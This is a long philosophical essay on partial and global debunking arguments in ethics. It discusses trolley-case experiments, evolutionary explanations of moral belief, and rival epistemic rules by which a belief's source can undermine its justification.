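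Kumar and May add that even the studies that find an effect rarely show disgust changing people's minds. On a 100-point scale of wrongness, the disgusted group might rate an innocent act 15 on average and the other group 5, so both groups think there is little or nothing wrong with it. Disgust at the act itself may well have more influence, but that influence is harder to dismiss as a mistake. Someone disgusted by a hypocrite is reacting to the hypocrisy, and Kumar and May cite evidence that people's disgust adjusts as they learn.

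The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that moral intuitions are too unreliable to trust without other support, because they can change with the wording and order of the cases people are asked to judge. Nobody thinks the order in which a questionnaire describes acts affects whether they are wrong. Kumar and May report a meta-analysis of these framing effects by Joanna Demaree-Cotton, which found that roughly 80% of the judgments did not change. She left out studies that had found no effect, so the figure for moral judgments in general is probably higher.

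Someone who knew that even a fifth of her moral judgments depended on the order of the questions would have some reason to doubt all of them, unless she could tell which ones were affected. Kumar and May think she often can, because the changes occur mostly when people are already unsure or when the dilemma is tricky, for instance because it involves probabilities. They know of no experiment in which order or wording reversed people's condemnation of a man who deliberately poisons an innocent co-worker. People's judgments do depend heavily on whether he meant to do it, as they should.

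### The debunker's dilemma

May's *Defending Moral Judgment* concludes from results like these that an argument against a large class of moral beliefs can identify a substantial influence or a defective one, but not one that is both. Kumar and May develop this conclusion, which they call the debunker's dilemma. The dilemma arises because a large class of beliefs has many different causes. A process general enough to affect all the beliefs will probably be a good basis for some of them, while a plainly bad process tends to affect only a few or to affect each one slightly.

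| Influence | How much it affects judgments | Whether it is a bad basis for them |
|---|---|---|
| Order and wording | About one judgment in five changes, leaving out studies with no effect | Yes |
| Disgust unrelated to the case | Effect of 0.11, and no significant effect after correction | Yes |
| Personal force in intended harms | 0.59 to 1.10 points on a nine-point scale | Probably |
| Deliberate violence against the victim, with force and intention together | Accounts for more of the footbridge verdict than force alone | Disputed |
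| Natural selection | Probably large, mostly through concerns such as fairness, loyalty and harm | Disputed |

The trolley data fit the dilemma fairly well. Kumar and May agree with Greene that it seems morally irrelevant whose muscles supply the force. But much of force's effect on people's judgments occurs when the agent deliberately uses it to harm someone, which is close to what the law calls battery. People who object more strongly to battery are not obviously making a mistake. Greene separately argues that automatic responses are unreliable guides to problems with which people have too little experience. Kumar and May accept the principle but doubt that most deontological intuitions concern such problems. For example, people don't seem to lack the experience needed to judge that slavery is wrong whatever its benefits.

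Kumar and May deal with natural selection in a similar way. Selection gave people concerns about reciprocity and harm, and people form moral beliefs guided by those concerns, not by asking what would help them reproduce. Kumar and May compare this with a parent who punishes a child whenever the parent gets angry. If lying, stealing and hitting are what anger the parent, the child learns something about right and wrong, even though anger sounds like a hopeless moral teacher. The comparison works only if reciprocity and harm do matter morally, which a global debunker will not grant. A partial debunker has less reason to object, since she relies on some of the same concerns.

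The dilemma is a generalisation from a handful of arguments, and Kumar and May allow that an exception is possible. Most of the data are also averages, so a shift of 0.59 points could mean that everyone became slightly less approving or that a minority changed their minds completely. For that minority, personal force might be the main basis of the verdict after all. A debunker who defines her target by the process that produces the belief, as Cosker-Rowland recommends, can challenge those people's beliefs without claiming to have explained everyone else's.

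### Arguing from inconsistency

Kumar and May's remedy is to ask why people judge two similar cases differently, rather than why they hold a whole class of beliefs. Experiments are well suited to explaining such differences in judgment. The argument needs two premises: that some difference between the cases is the main basis for a person's different judgments, and that this difference is morally irrelevant. It follows that she is unjustified in holding at least one of the two judgments.

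In Greene's experiment, someone might think it wrong for Joe to push the workman with a pole but acceptable for him to open the trapdoor with the nearby switch. In both cases Joe stands close to the workman, doesn't touch him, kills him deliberately and uses his body to save five people. The experiment suggests that her verdicts differ because only the push involves personal force. If she agrees that killing with a pole is morally no worse than killing with a trapdoor, she has no good reason to treat the cases differently.

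She doesn't yet know which verdict to change. She could decide that the pole is acceptable too, as a utilitarian would, or that the trapdoor is as bad as the pole. The inconsistency doesn't favour either, so to choose she needs some other reason to be more confident about one of the cases. Singer's argument about distant children includes such a reason. An experiment by Jay Musen suggests that people feel a stronger duty to a nearby drowning child than to a distant starving one merely because of the distance. If distance is irrelevant, consistency alone would permit people to ignore both children. Singer concludes that they must help both because it is more plausible that one must save the drowning child than that one may ignore the starving one.

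Each of Greene's participants read only one version of the footbridge case, so the experiment shows that the two groups gave different answers, but not that any particular person holds inconsistent beliefs. To apply the argument to herself, a reader would have to consider both versions and find that she judges them differently and that no other difference between them affects her judgment.

She also has to describe the difference correctly. Someone who supports affirmative action for Black applicants but not for white ones is probably responding to a history of mistreatment, which is a respectable reason, rather than to skin colour. Kumar and May raise the same worry about Singer's remark that it cannot matter whether a way of killing was available a million years ago. People could let each other starve then, while advanced methods of torture are recent, and there are good reasons to judge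 those two ways of killing differently, even if the difference Singer describes sounds irrelevant in the abstract.

This kind of argument can also undermine a principle. Defenders of the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm intended as a means as worse than harm foreseen as a side effect, often appeal to people's different reactions to the footbridge and switch cases. If personal force explains most of that difference, the difference no longer supports the doctrine. However, McHugh and colleagues found that the distinction between means and side effects also has its own influence on people's reactions. They cite a meta-analysis by Adam Feltz and May, which found that this influence is small and depends partly on personal force. The doctrine loses some of its intuitive support, but probably not all of it.

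### How good the evolutionary story has to be

Singer's original argument rests on a claim about natural selection, so it needs evidence about prehistory that an argument from inconsistency does not. Isserow (2019), in *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, argues that a debunking argument of this kind is only as strong as the evidence for its evolutionary story. If the story is doubtful, the debunker has shown only that a doubtful hypothesis would threaten moral knowledge if it were true. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, similarly objects to philosophers who treat the empirical details as largely irrelevant.

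Isserow's examples come from global arguments. Joyce claims that moral judgment evolved because it made people cooperate better, but Isserow argues that much older emotions could already have done this. A hunter who would feel guilty about betraying his partner has a reason not to do it, and blushing, which is hard to fake, shows others that they can trust him. A new trait is less likely to evolve when existing traits can do the same job. Joyce also thinks that moral judgment requires language. But language itself depends on a good deal of cooperation, so people were probably cooperating long before moral judgment could have helped them.

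Some evolutionary stories would not undermine moral beliefs. The biologist Francisco Ayala thinks that the moral capacity is a by-product of general intelligence, which lets people foresee the consequences of their actions, compare them and choose between them. Selection favoured foresight because it helped people make tools, among other things. If the same abilities let people reason well about morality, their moral beliefs may still track the truth. Isserow finds problems in Ayala's account too. She thinks the evidence is too weak to choose between the debunking stories and the others, so people should suspend judgment about which is correct.

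Kahane sets a lower standard. He thinks it doesn't matter whether any particular evolutionary explanation is true, provided that some such explanation is likely. The debunker might only need to show that an off-track origin is significantly more plausible than a truth-tracking one. He also thinks the debunker's opponent wouldn't be helped by discovering that a moral disposition arose by chance or as a by-product, because that would make its origin even more like a coin flip.

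Kahane is right that a debunker need not reconstruct the lives of early humans in detail. But Ayala treats morality as a by-product of general reasoning, which, unlike a coin flip, might track moral truths even though it did not evolve to do so. Kahane therefore needs the off-track stories, taken together, to be more likely than stories like Ayala's, and Isserow doubts that anyone can assign definite probabilities to them. Her objection seems stronger than his case when the target is morality as a whole, but his standard is easier to meet for a narrow target. It is hard to see how general reasoning would lead people to treat pushing someone with a pole as worse than dropping them through a trapdoor, whatever the true history of that reaction.

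Isserow also argues that uncertainty about the past may itself undermine moral knowledge. She imagines Leia, who takes a pill before a test of colour recognition. The pill is either a placebo or a drug that gives people beliefs about colours that have nothing to do with the colours in front of them, and Leia has no idea which she took. She looks at a square and writes "yellow". Isserow thinks that Leia doesn't know the square is yellow, even if she took the placebo, because she can't say whether she formed her belief reliably. Someone who suspends judgment about whether evolution made her moral faculties reliable would be in the same position.

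If this argument works, a debunker hardly needs a causal premise, since ignorance about the source would be enough. But that wouldn't help someone who wants to debunk only part of morality. Singer's claim that selection did not produce concern for strangers is also speculation about prehistory, and the evidence for it is no better than the evidence about close-range violence. If a possible bad origin discredits the objection to pushing the stranger, it also discredits the judgment that five deaths are worse than one. The partial debunker needs evidence against only the first judgment, and comparisons like the one between the pole and the trapdoor are more likely to provide it than the evolutionary record.

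## Choosing the rule by which a source undermines a belief

Mere uncertainty about a belief's origin seems to destroy knowledge in Isserow's example of Leia and the colour pill. If it always did, people would have no moral knowledge, since hardly anyone can be sure where her moral beliefs came from. A debunker therefore needs a rule that connects facts about a belief's source with the belief's justification. Kahane's epistemic premise, that the source is off track, does not specify this rule. Some proposed rules would spread doubt from one moral intuition to everything anybody believes, while others would confine it to the beliefs the debunker is attacking.

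### Whether someone would hold the belief anyway

Cosker-Rowland finds the following rule in Kahane's work:

- *Insensitivity:* If a person would believe p even if p were false, this fact, or her reasonable belief in it, undermines her justification for believing p.

*Only All Naturalists Should Worry About Only One Evolutionary Debunking Argument* (Bogardus 2016) illustrates the idea with a thermometer. Smith believes her office is 70 degrees Fahrenheit because the thermometer reads 70. If the office were colder, the thermometer would read differently and she would believe something else. Kahane's doting mother, by contrast, would admire her son whatever he did. A partial debunker can argue that the objection to pushing the stranger off the footbridge resembles the mother's belief, because the push would alarm people even if it were permissible. The debunker would add that the judgment that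 five deaths are worse than one is more like Smith's belief.

Roger White's jury example, which Bogardus quotes, shows that Insensitivity is too strict. The jurors justifiably believe that the defendant is guilty because they have fingerprints, eyewitness reports and a DNA match. They must then be justified in believing that nobody framed him by planting all this evidence. But if somebody had framed him, the jurors would have seen the same evidence and would still have believed that nobody had. Under Insensitivity, they are not justified in believing that nobody framed him, and so not justified in believing that he is guilty. The same reasoning applies to almost any belief that rests on good but inconclusive evidence, so a debunker who relies on Insensitivity casts doubt on much more than moral beliefs.

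The rule may also be too weak to undermine the moral beliefs she is attacking. Sinclair considers the judgment that Jones acts wrongly when he tortures someone. People make this judgment partly because the torture causes unwanted agony. Suppose the agony makes the act wrong. Then if the act had not been wrong, there would have been no agony, and nobody would have judged it wrong. The judgment is therefore sensitive to the moral truth, even if evolution explains why people respond to agony.

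A deontologist can say something similar about the footbridge. If pushing the man is wrong because it uses his body to stop the trolley, then a push that wasn't wrong would be one that didn't use him. Greene's experiments found that people object less when the push is only a side effect. So whether the objection is sensitive depends on what makes acts wrong, which the deontologist and the utilitarian disagree about.

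Some debunkers seem to rely on a different condition, called safety: the way someone formed a belief must not be one that could easily have led her to a false one. The biologist E. O. Wilson and the philosopher Michael Ruse suggested that if human beings had evolved to live like termites, they would find it beautiful and moral to eat the dead. This kind of story covers the whole moral faculty, including concern for the five people on the track. Bogardus answers with a bridge that a driver crosses on her way home. Earlier that day some teenagers tried to blow it up, but their matches were wet. The bridge might easily have been unsafe by the time she reached it, but it was in fact perfectly safe. Similarly, a different evolutionary history might have given people unreliable moral faculties without this showing that their actual faculties are unreliable. (Bogardus also denies that knowledge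 requires safety.)

### Good reason to believe that a source is unreliable

Cosker-Rowland replaces Insensitivity with a rule called *Good Reason to Believe Unreliable*. It concerns someone who believes p because p seems true to her. Something undermines her justification if two conditions hold:

1. She has good reason to believe that X occurred and that X is responsible for p's seeming true to her.
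2. She should believe that X would make p seem true to her even if p were false.

The jurors keep their justification under this rule. A conspiracy would have made the defendant seem guilty even if he was innocent, but they have no good reason to believe that there was one. Similarly, a brain in a vat would believe that it had a body, but no one has good reason to believe that they are a brain in a vat. Evolution is different because people know that it happened.

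Blake does lose her justification. In her case, X is the subliminal priming. The email gives her good reason to believe that she may have been primed, and that the priming would have made the evidence for virtual reality therapy look good to her even if it was poor. If the email had put the chance of priming at one in a thousand, the first condition would not hold and she could go on believing in the therapy.

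Cosker-Rowland leaves open how good the reason must be, but suggests a probability above one half for readers who want a number. Blake's case is closer to this threshold than it looks. Before she read the data, her chance of being in the primed group was one half. The data then convinced her, along with everyone else in the primed group. If they convinced only half of the other group, the probability that she saw the cues rises to two-thirds. If they convinced everyone in both groups, it stays at one half, but then the cues seem to have made no difference. One half may still be too high a threshold, since many people would worry about a one-in-three chance of having been manipulated.

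The rule also needs a third condition. Someone who acquires good scientific evidence for a claim would believe the claim even if the evidence were misleading, and she shouldn't lose her justification for that reason. Cosker-Rowland therefore considers adding that the person must have good reason to think X irrelevant to whether p is true, and that this reason must not depend on her view about p. For example, an opponent of vaccines might point out that his friend believes in them only because she went to medical school. He thinks medical schools spread myths about vaccines because he already believes that vaccines don't work, so he has given her no reason to doubt her belief. Blake, by contrast, can see that subliminal cues have nothing to do with whether the therapy works, whatever she thinks of the therapy.

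A debunker who accepts this rule can examine moral beliefs group by group. Tersman objects that people can think up debunking explanations for nearly every moral intuition. He concludes that a partial debunker must find some intuitions that have no such explanation, or for which a better explanation exists. Cosker-Rowland replies that a possible explanation is not yet a good reason to believe it. (The same reply is directed at Regina Rini, who argues that debunkers face an endless demand to vouch for their sources.)

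For example, Tersman suggests that people accept impartial consequentialism because they put too much value on simple theories. Perhaps they do, but the main reason for calling it *too much* is that consequentialism leaves out something morally important, and a consequentialist doesn't accept that. This is a good reply, but it also means she can't call the difference between pushing someone and throwing a switch irrelevant merely because her own theory implies that it is.

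### Lacking support and having evidence of error

In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova contrasts two demands that a debunker might make. The first is that people give up every belief they have no good reason to think true. The second is that they give up only the beliefs they have good reason to think mistaken. Vavova compares the first to presuming beliefs guilty and the second to presuming them innocent.

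On either version, a good reason has to be independent of the belief in question. Someone who hears a debunking argument against her belief that pain is bad cannot answer that pain is bad and so evolution must have led her to the truth. That would be like dismissing all evidence against a belief on the grounds that the belief is true.

Street defends the stricter demand. She compares evolution to a careless hypnotist who plants beliefs about American history in people's minds. Those people have no reason to think the hypnotist would give them true beliefs, whereas pupils have reason to think a competent teacher would.

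Vavova replies that the same demand would undermine everything people believe about their surroundings. A person can check her eyesight against her hearing or touch. But if she has to find a reason to trust all her senses at once, without relying on any of them, she must set aside everything she has learned by using them, including all of science and therefore the theory of evolution. She then has no basis for arguing that perception is reliable, so she must give up her beliefs about the world. The debunker also loses her evidence about where moral beliefs came from, but she no longer needs it, because the demand alone leads to scepticism about everything.

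Under the milder demand, doubt can stay partial, because evidence of error in one group of beliefs need not be evidence of error in another. Vavova's example is an experiment in which people preferred job applicants with stereotypically white names to applicants with stereotypically black names, though their CVs were otherwise identical. An employer who thinks Emily is better suited to a job than Lakisha can learn from this that she may be mistaken. She doesn't have to doubt that Emily can type, or that people should hire the better candidate. She needs some of her other beliefs, including that race is irrelevant to the job, to see why the experiment should worry her.

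Vavova generalises this into a rule of thumb that the more a debunking argument targets, the weaker it is likely to be. She compares debunking to disagreement. Someone who shares most of your moral views but disagrees about abortion gives you some reason to think again. A psychopath who disagrees with you about every moral question gives you less, because you agree on too little for his opinion to count as evidence of your error. By this rule, a partial debunker has better prospects than a global one. Vavova still thinks that evolutionary arguments against deontology fail, partly because evolution would also explain altruism, but she objects to the evidence rather than to partial debunking.

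Vavova mostly uses "mistaken" to mean false, but discovering something like the Napoleon pill gives nobody a reason to think that Napoleon won at Waterloo. She mentions another version of the rule, which says that people must give up a belief if they have good reason to think their evidence doesn't support it. This version fits debunking arguments better, although she notes that it is more controversial. Some epistemologists think a person can reasonably believe something while also believing that her evidence doesn't support it.

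### Calibrationism and independence

Calibrationism is the view that people should adjust their beliefs to evidence about their own reliability. In *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, Koon (2021) uses it to defend a global argument against moral realism. Calibrationists distinguish first-order evidence, which bears on whether a belief is true, from higher-order evidence, which bears on how well the believer can judge. Under Koon's rule, people lose their justification for the beliefs a mechanism produces if the balance of independent evidence suggests that the mechanism is unreliable.

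The word "independent" is important, as Koon's example shows. A researcher tells a colleague that she has put a drug in his coffee that makes half of those who take it hallucinate geese and has no effect on the others. On his way home he sees three geese in a field. He reasons that he can't be hallucinating, because if he were he would only be imagining geese, and he can *see* that these are real. This is bad reasoning even if the drug had no effect on him. The warning casts doubt on his experiences of geese, so he has to set them aside while he works out how far to trust them. Calibrationists call this the independence requirement.

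Koon's rule does not lead to scepticism about perception. Under this rule, people lose their justification for perceptual beliefs only if they have independent evidence that their senses are unreliable. They have no such evidence, though they may also have no independent evidence that their senses are reliable. In this respect the rule resembles Vavova's milder demand.

Koon nevertheless reaches a global conclusion about morality. Koon argues that natural selection shaped the moral sense mainly to make people cooperate, and that something made for one purpose usually fails at others, just as the heart pumps blood well but can't do arithmetic. If moral facts are independent of human minds, a moral sense that evolved for cooperation is therefore unlikely to detect them. A realist might answer that morality is largely about cooperation, but Koon thinks people believe this only because cooperation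 seems right to them, and that they have to set that impression aside.

Vavova objects that nobody can tell whether people are likely to be wrong about morality without assuming something about what morality is like. Koon replies with the case of Pete, who believes a physicist's claim that a clicking box detects "morphic resonance fields". When Pete learns that the box is a faulty metronome, he should stop trusting it, even though he has no idea what these fields are. Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, adds the case of a child who hears of such fields on television and asks her father whether she is a good judge of them. If he says no, she has good reason to distrust her judgments about them, even if she knows nothing else about them.

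These cases show that Vavova's objection is too sweeping. They give less support to the claim that the moral sense is unreliable, because Pete's only reason to think the box worked was the physicist's word. The news about the metronome undermines that testimony, which may be enough to explain why he should stop trusting the box.

For a partial debunker, the effect of calibrationism depends on how she divides the mind into faculties. Koon treats the moral sense as a single faculty that produces intuitions about both cases and principles. If evidence shows that this faculty is unreliable, people must set aside the judgment that five deaths are worse than one along with the objection to pushing. If the evidence concerns only alarm at close-range violence, they need to set aside only the judgments that come from this alarm, and can use their other moral beliefs to assess it. The independence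 requirement then helps the debunker, because it prevents her opponent from defending the alarm by citing how wrong pushing seems.

Koon regards the independence requirement as the least secure part of the argument. Thomas Kelly's rival "total evidence" view omits it, so how things seem to a person still counts among her evidence even after she learns that her judgment may be unreliable. On that view, a debunking argument would often succeed, but a sufficiently strong intuition might survive it. The intuition against pushing would then still count as evidence, and the debunker would have to weigh it against her evidence about its source.

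Doubt can also spread to the rule itself. A debunker who attacks all beliefs about value may have to include beliefs about what counts as a good reason to believe something, and her own rule is one of these. Vavova thinks such an argument defeats itself. Koon disagrees, and imagines a man who learns that a drug has distorted his reasoning about both moral and epistemic norms. He would be sensible to suspend judgment about the moral conclusions he reached under its influence, even though he can't fully trust the reasoning that leads him to do so. A partial debunker can avoid this dispute by not attacking beliefs about evidence.

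### Third-factor explanations

Many realists answer global debunking by explaining why evolved moral beliefs would match the moral truth anyway. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, takes the strongest form of the challenge to be explaining why people's normative beliefs correlate with normative truths that don't depend on them. Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) sets out his approach. Two sets of facts usually match because one causes or constitutes the other, but a realist of Enoch's kind can't use either explanation. That leaves the possibility that a third factor is responsible for both.

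Enoch's third factor is survival. Selection favoured creatures that pursued survival, and so disposed people to believe that survival is good. Since survival is at least somewhat good, their beliefs tend to be true, even though no moral fact caused them. Other philosophers have built similar explanations on the badness of pain, the value of well-being or the existence of rights.

The explanation depends on the premise that survival is good, the sort of belief a global debunker questions. Koon therefore rejects third-factor explanations as violations of the independence requirement. People find it plausible that goodness depends on survival or well-being because these things seem good to them. Without these intuitions, they would have no more reason to connect goodness with well-being than with misery.

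Sinclair's discussion of Jones suggests a partial defence. He distinguishes assuming a moral truth to explain moral beliefs, which may beg the question, from assuming one to test whether the debunker's conclusion follows from her premises. The debunker must show that it does, so her opponent may point to a possible situation in which the evolutionary story is true and moral beliefs still track the truth. This shows a gap in her argument, but it would not reassure someone who had begun to doubt that survival is good.

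A deontologist could try to answer partial debunking in the same way, by arguing that selection gave people an aversion to violence at close quarters, that such violence is especially wrong, and that the aversion therefore matches the moral truth. But if anyone may assume the belief under attack, no debunking argument can succeed. The doting mother could admit that love makes her think her son admirable and still defend her belief by assuming that he is.

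Enoch's more modest assumption, that survival is good, offers little help to someone defending the intuition about pushing. It might explain why people are right to value lives, and perhaps why they are right to discourage violence in general. It doesn't explain why killing a man with a pole would be worse than killing him with a trapdoor, since one person dies and five survive in both cases. A third-factor explanation could therefore block global debunking without protecting the intuition about pushing. It might even help a partial debunker, who could admit that evolution produced some of the beliefs she keeps and argue that they match the truth anyway. She would have to explain why she may assume that survival is good if her opponent may not assume that pushing is wrong. Her best answer is probably that both sides of the trolley debate accept that survival is good but disagree about pushing.

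Other replies to global debunking have a similarly limited effect. Jonathan Fuqua argues that people are far more certain that torturing children is wrong than of any premise in a debunking argument. Koon thinks this reply also violates independence. Even if it works, few people are as certain about the footbridge case as they are about torture.

Bogardus points out that evolutionary arguments threaten moral beliefs only if these rest on feelings or other mental states that an evolved moral faculty supplies. A rationalist, who thinks that people can grasp some moral truths directly by reason, can exempt beliefs acquired in this way, but not those that come from disgust or alarm. De Lazari-Radek and Singer say something similar about universal benevolence, but a deontologist might claim rational insight too.

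Klenk (2017), in *Old Wine in New Bottles*, gives a more general reason for separating the two kinds of argument. He argues that Street's global argument depends on the realist's claim that moral facts are independent of minds and have no effects, which makes it hard to see how anybody could know them. He thinks evolution isn't essential to the argument, because the same difficulty arises for abstract mathematical objects, whatever the history of people's beliefs about numbers. An argument that does rely on the causal history of beliefs needs evidence that the cause has led people astray. In Klenk's view, this requires moral assumptions that a global debunker can't make, so the argument either defeats itself or applies only to some moral beliefs. If he is right, a realist who explains how moral knowledge is possible has answered the global argument but not a partial one about disgust or alarm.

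### Whether debunking requires objectivism

Philosophers also disagree about what a debunker must assume about the nature of morality. Kahane requires debunkers to assume objectivism. Others, including Joyce, assume only cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express beliefs rather than attitudes such as approval. Sinclair assumes still less, only that moral judgments can be justified. Even quasi-realists such as Simon Blackburn can accept this, because they hold that people can properly call moral judgments true or justified even though these judgments don't fundamentally represent facts. If a moral judgment has to meet certain standards to be justified, its origin may make it fail to meet them.

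If, for instance, a justified moral judgment must survive calm reflection, then a judgment that someone makes only while alarmed by a vivid description is unjustified, whether or not there are independent moral facts. Kahane's claim is more plausible if limited to the objection that evolution shaped moral beliefs regardless of whether they were true.

The difference matters most for constructivists, who think that moral truths depend on people's evaluative attitudes, perhaps the attitudes they would have after full and consistent reflection. Koon observes that constructivists about the norms of belief can explain how people know those norms, since people can learn about their own minds and practices by introspection and observation. A constructivist about morality can say that she knows her deepest values in the same way.

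She can still be wrong about what those values imply, so partial debunking is still useful. An employer who cares about fairness and considers race irrelevant to the job may discover that an applicant's name affected her choice. Her preference for Emily conflicts with values she holds more firmly, so she has reason to doubt it. Likewise, someone may learn that she objects to pushing mainly because of the muscular force involved, and find on reflection that she doesn't care whether muscles or gravity supply the force. Her objection is then mistaken by her own standards. If she still cares after thinking it through, the evolutionary origin of her concern gives her no reason to drop it.

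Doubt of this kind can't spread to all of a constructivist's values at once, because she needs some of them to judge the others. But it is less useful in an argument with somebody else. A utilitarian constructivist can discredit a deontologist's intuition only by showing that it conflicts with the deontologist's own values.

### The rules compared

| Rule | What it undermines | How far doubt spreads |
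|---|---|---|
| Insensitivity | Beliefs that a person would hold even if they were false | To well-supported beliefs such as the jurors'; among moral beliefs, it depends on what makes acts wrong |
| Safety | Beliefs formed in a way that could easily have led to error | To all moral beliefs, if a different evolutionary history counts as an easy possibility |
| Vavova's severe demand | Beliefs that a person has no independent reason to think true | To everything, including the theory of evolution |
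| Vavova's milder demand | Beliefs that a person has independent reason to think mistaken | As far as the evidence of error |
| Good Reason to Believe Unreliable | Beliefs that a person has good reason to trace to a source that would make them seem true even if they were false | To other beliefs only if there is good reason to trace them to such a source |
| Calibrationism with independence | Beliefs from a mechanism that the balance of independent evidence suggests is unreliable | To everything the mechanism produces, which is all of morality if there is a single moral sense |
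| Kelly's total evidence view | Beliefs whose support is too weak to outweigh the evidence of unreliability | Less far than under calibrationism, because strong intuitions may survive |
| Constructivist test | Judgments that conflict with the person's more firmly held values | Never to all her values at once |

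## Checking whether the same source explains the beliefs one keeps

Under the milder rules of defeat, a debunker may keep a moral belief as long as nobody has good reason to trace it to the source she is attacking. Whether any of her moral beliefs meet this condition is largely a question of fact. In 2006 Street and Joyce each published an argument that every moral belief can be traced to natural selection. If either is right, a partial debunker who attacks that source cannot keep any of her moral beliefs.

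### Street's and Joyce's global arguments

Street's argument covers all judgments about value and about what people have reason to do. As Kahane and Vavova present it, it runs roughly like this:

1. Some evaluative tendencies help a creature survive and reproduce far more than others do, so natural selection favoured them. Human beings tend to think, for example, that they have reason to stay alive, to help their relatives and to repay kindness.
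2. People build their more considered judgments out of these tendencies. Selection has therefore shaped the whole system, including beliefs it did not produce directly.
3. An objectivist has to say how selection is related to truths about value that do not depend on anyone's attitudes.
4. She could say that selection tracked those truths. Street thinks this is bad science, because it is simpler to suppose that the tendencies spread by making people behave in useful ways.
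5. She could say instead that there is no relation. Then selection pushed people's values in directions that have nothing to do with the truth, and most of their evaluative judgments are probably off track.
6. That conclusion is incredible, so objectivism is false.

Street supports the second step with an imagined history. A male lion that takes a new mate kills the cubs she had with another male, and she soon accepts him. Street argues that if humans had evolved like lions, men would have felt that the situation called for killing a new mate's children by another man, and women would not have held it against them.

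Joyce's argument concerns moral beliefs only:

1. People make moral judgments because a moral sense evolved among their ancestors.
2. The best account of how it evolved nowhere assumes that any moral belief is true.
3. The process that produced moral beliefs is therefore independent of their truth.
4. So people have no grounds for holding these beliefs, or for holding their opposites.

Joyce accepts this conclusion, whereas Street uses hers to refute objectivism. Joyce can confine his conclusion to morality because he thinks only moral claims purport to bind people whatever their attitudes. People still have reasons that depend on what they want, and these may include a reason to keep using moral language as a useful fiction. Kahane points out that this difference between Joyce and Street does not help a partial debunker such as Singer, who cannot use either argument against deontology and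 still believe in an objective duty to relieve suffering.

The causal claim in these arguments is very ambitious. Street says that human values are "thoroughly saturated with evolutionary influence", and Kahane asks whether she means all, most or just many of them. He finds "all" implausible, because values vary so much between cultures and periods. Perhaps evolution has influenced many of them and nobody knows which. That would be a reason to suspend judgment for a while, but people might be able to find out which. Street seems to have some idea how, since she picks examples that selection explains especially well. To reach a sceptical conclusion about the rest, she must also claim that later influences on people's values, such as culture or reflection, did not make them more reliable.

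Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, doubts even her examples. There is some evidence that male chimpanzees routinely kill infants to make the mothers sexually receptive, so men may have inherited a similar impulse. Yet no society tolerates such killings, according to Cofnas. Mothers, fathers and children have evolved motives for opposing them. He also notes that an impulse to favour one's own relatives is not a belief that everyone should favour theirs. And moral beliefs can change within a few generations, which is too fast for natural selection to explain.

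Nobody has shown that natural selection accounts for every moral belief. This helps a partial debunker only a little, because the tendencies that Street explains best, to value survival and to help other people, seem close to the beliefs a utilitarian wants to keep.

### The charge that partial arguments undermine their authors

Singer thinks he can keep impartial altruism because it is not adaptive. Kahane replies that this achieves little even if it is true. He imagines a man strongly motivated to spend all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone complains that his grass is not special, and that if he should count any blades, he should count all the blades in the world. The complaint is fair, but if counting grass is pointless, then counting all the grass in the world is pointless too.

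In Kahane's view, impartial altruism is a reasoned extension of kin altruism. Utilitarians start with concern for their relatives, notice that their relatives aren't special, and extend the concern to everyone. If its origin in natural selection discredits the original concern, extending it consistently does not restore its support.

An egoist could use the same evidence. Greene asks whether anyone can in good conscience ignore distant children after learning that her indifference to them is an accident of evolution. Kahane imagines an egoist who asks whether anyone can in good conscience sacrifice her own welfare after learning that her sensitivity to other people's suffering is also such an accident.

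Utilitarians also need an account of well-being, because universal benevolence requires people to promote everyone's good but doesn't specify what that good is. The usual answer includes pleasure and freedom from pain, and Kahane thinks few beliefs are more obvious candidates for an evolutionary explanation than the belief that pain is bad. Creatures that didn't mind injury would have left few descendants. A utilitarian who gave up every evolved belief might therefore be left with a duty to promote everyone's good but no justified view of what that good is. Kahane speculates that any remaining view would be an elevated form of perfectionism, which values human excellence above comfort, and would be closer to Nietzsche's views than to Singer's.

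Tersman suggests that Christian ethics shaped impartial consequentialism, and this leads to a similar charge that does not rely on evolution. The charge is awkward for Singer, who cites Christian influence to discredit other people's views.

Vavova argues that the evolutionary explanation either adds nothing or discredits too much. Many people already believe that killing someone with a lever is morally no different from killing him with a push. They are surer of this than of any theory about prehistory, so the theory gives them no further reason to distrust their different reactions to the two cases. Someone who doesn't already believe it might learn something from the theory, but then the theory alone must discredit her objection to pushing. Vavova thinks it will then discredit altruism as well. She quotes Greene's phrase "garbage in, garbage out" and wonders why he isn't worried about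 this.

The first half of her argument seems too quick. A person may believe in the abstract that pulling a lever and pushing someone are morally alike, yet still feel strongly that pushing is worse. An explanation of the feeling could help them decide whether to give up the feeling or the belief. The second half is harder to answer, because it is difficult to think of an evolutionary explanation of the aversion to violence that could not also explain sympathy.

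### Whether every partial argument must spread

Cosker-Rowland separates two claims that the critics tend to treat as one. The first is that the partial arguments philosophers have made would also undermine the beliefs their authors keep. The second is that all partial arguments do this, and so lead to scepticism about most of morality. Even if Singer's argument fails in this way, someone who targets different beliefs, or keeps different ones, might avoid the problem. A single partial argument that doesn't undermine the beliefs its author keeps is enough to refute the second claim.

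The critics hold different versions of the second claim. Tersman comes closest to a general argument, since he thinks people can find a debunking explanation for nearly any intuition. Kahane predicts that evolutionary arguments will lead to radical upheaval if they work at all. Vavova says evolutionary stories cannot target "all and only the intended beliefs", but she expects modest arguments based on other evidence, such as the experiment with applicants' names, to succeed.

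Hanno Sauer addresses this question in his chapter *Debunking Contained* (2018). As Klenk explains in a review of Sauer's book, Sauer distinguishes the scope of a debunking argument from its depth. An argument's scope is global if it concerns all moral judgments and selective if it concerns only some. Its depth is whether it shows those judgments to be thoroughly, frequently or only somewhat unreliable. Sauer sees little reason to think that all moral judgments are thoroughly unjustified, but he is even more sceptical about selective arguments, because they easily overgeneralise.

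The idea of depth also suggests that a shared source need not cast equal doubt on every belief it influences. Suppose that Christian teaching accounts for nearly all of a woman's opposition to suicide but only a little of her concern for strangers, most of which she would have had anyway. Learning this should weaken her opposition to suicide much more than her concern for strangers. Tersman's suggestion therefore threatens Singer only if Christianity accounts for most of the impartial concern that Singer relies on.

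### Whether evolution would favour concern for strangers

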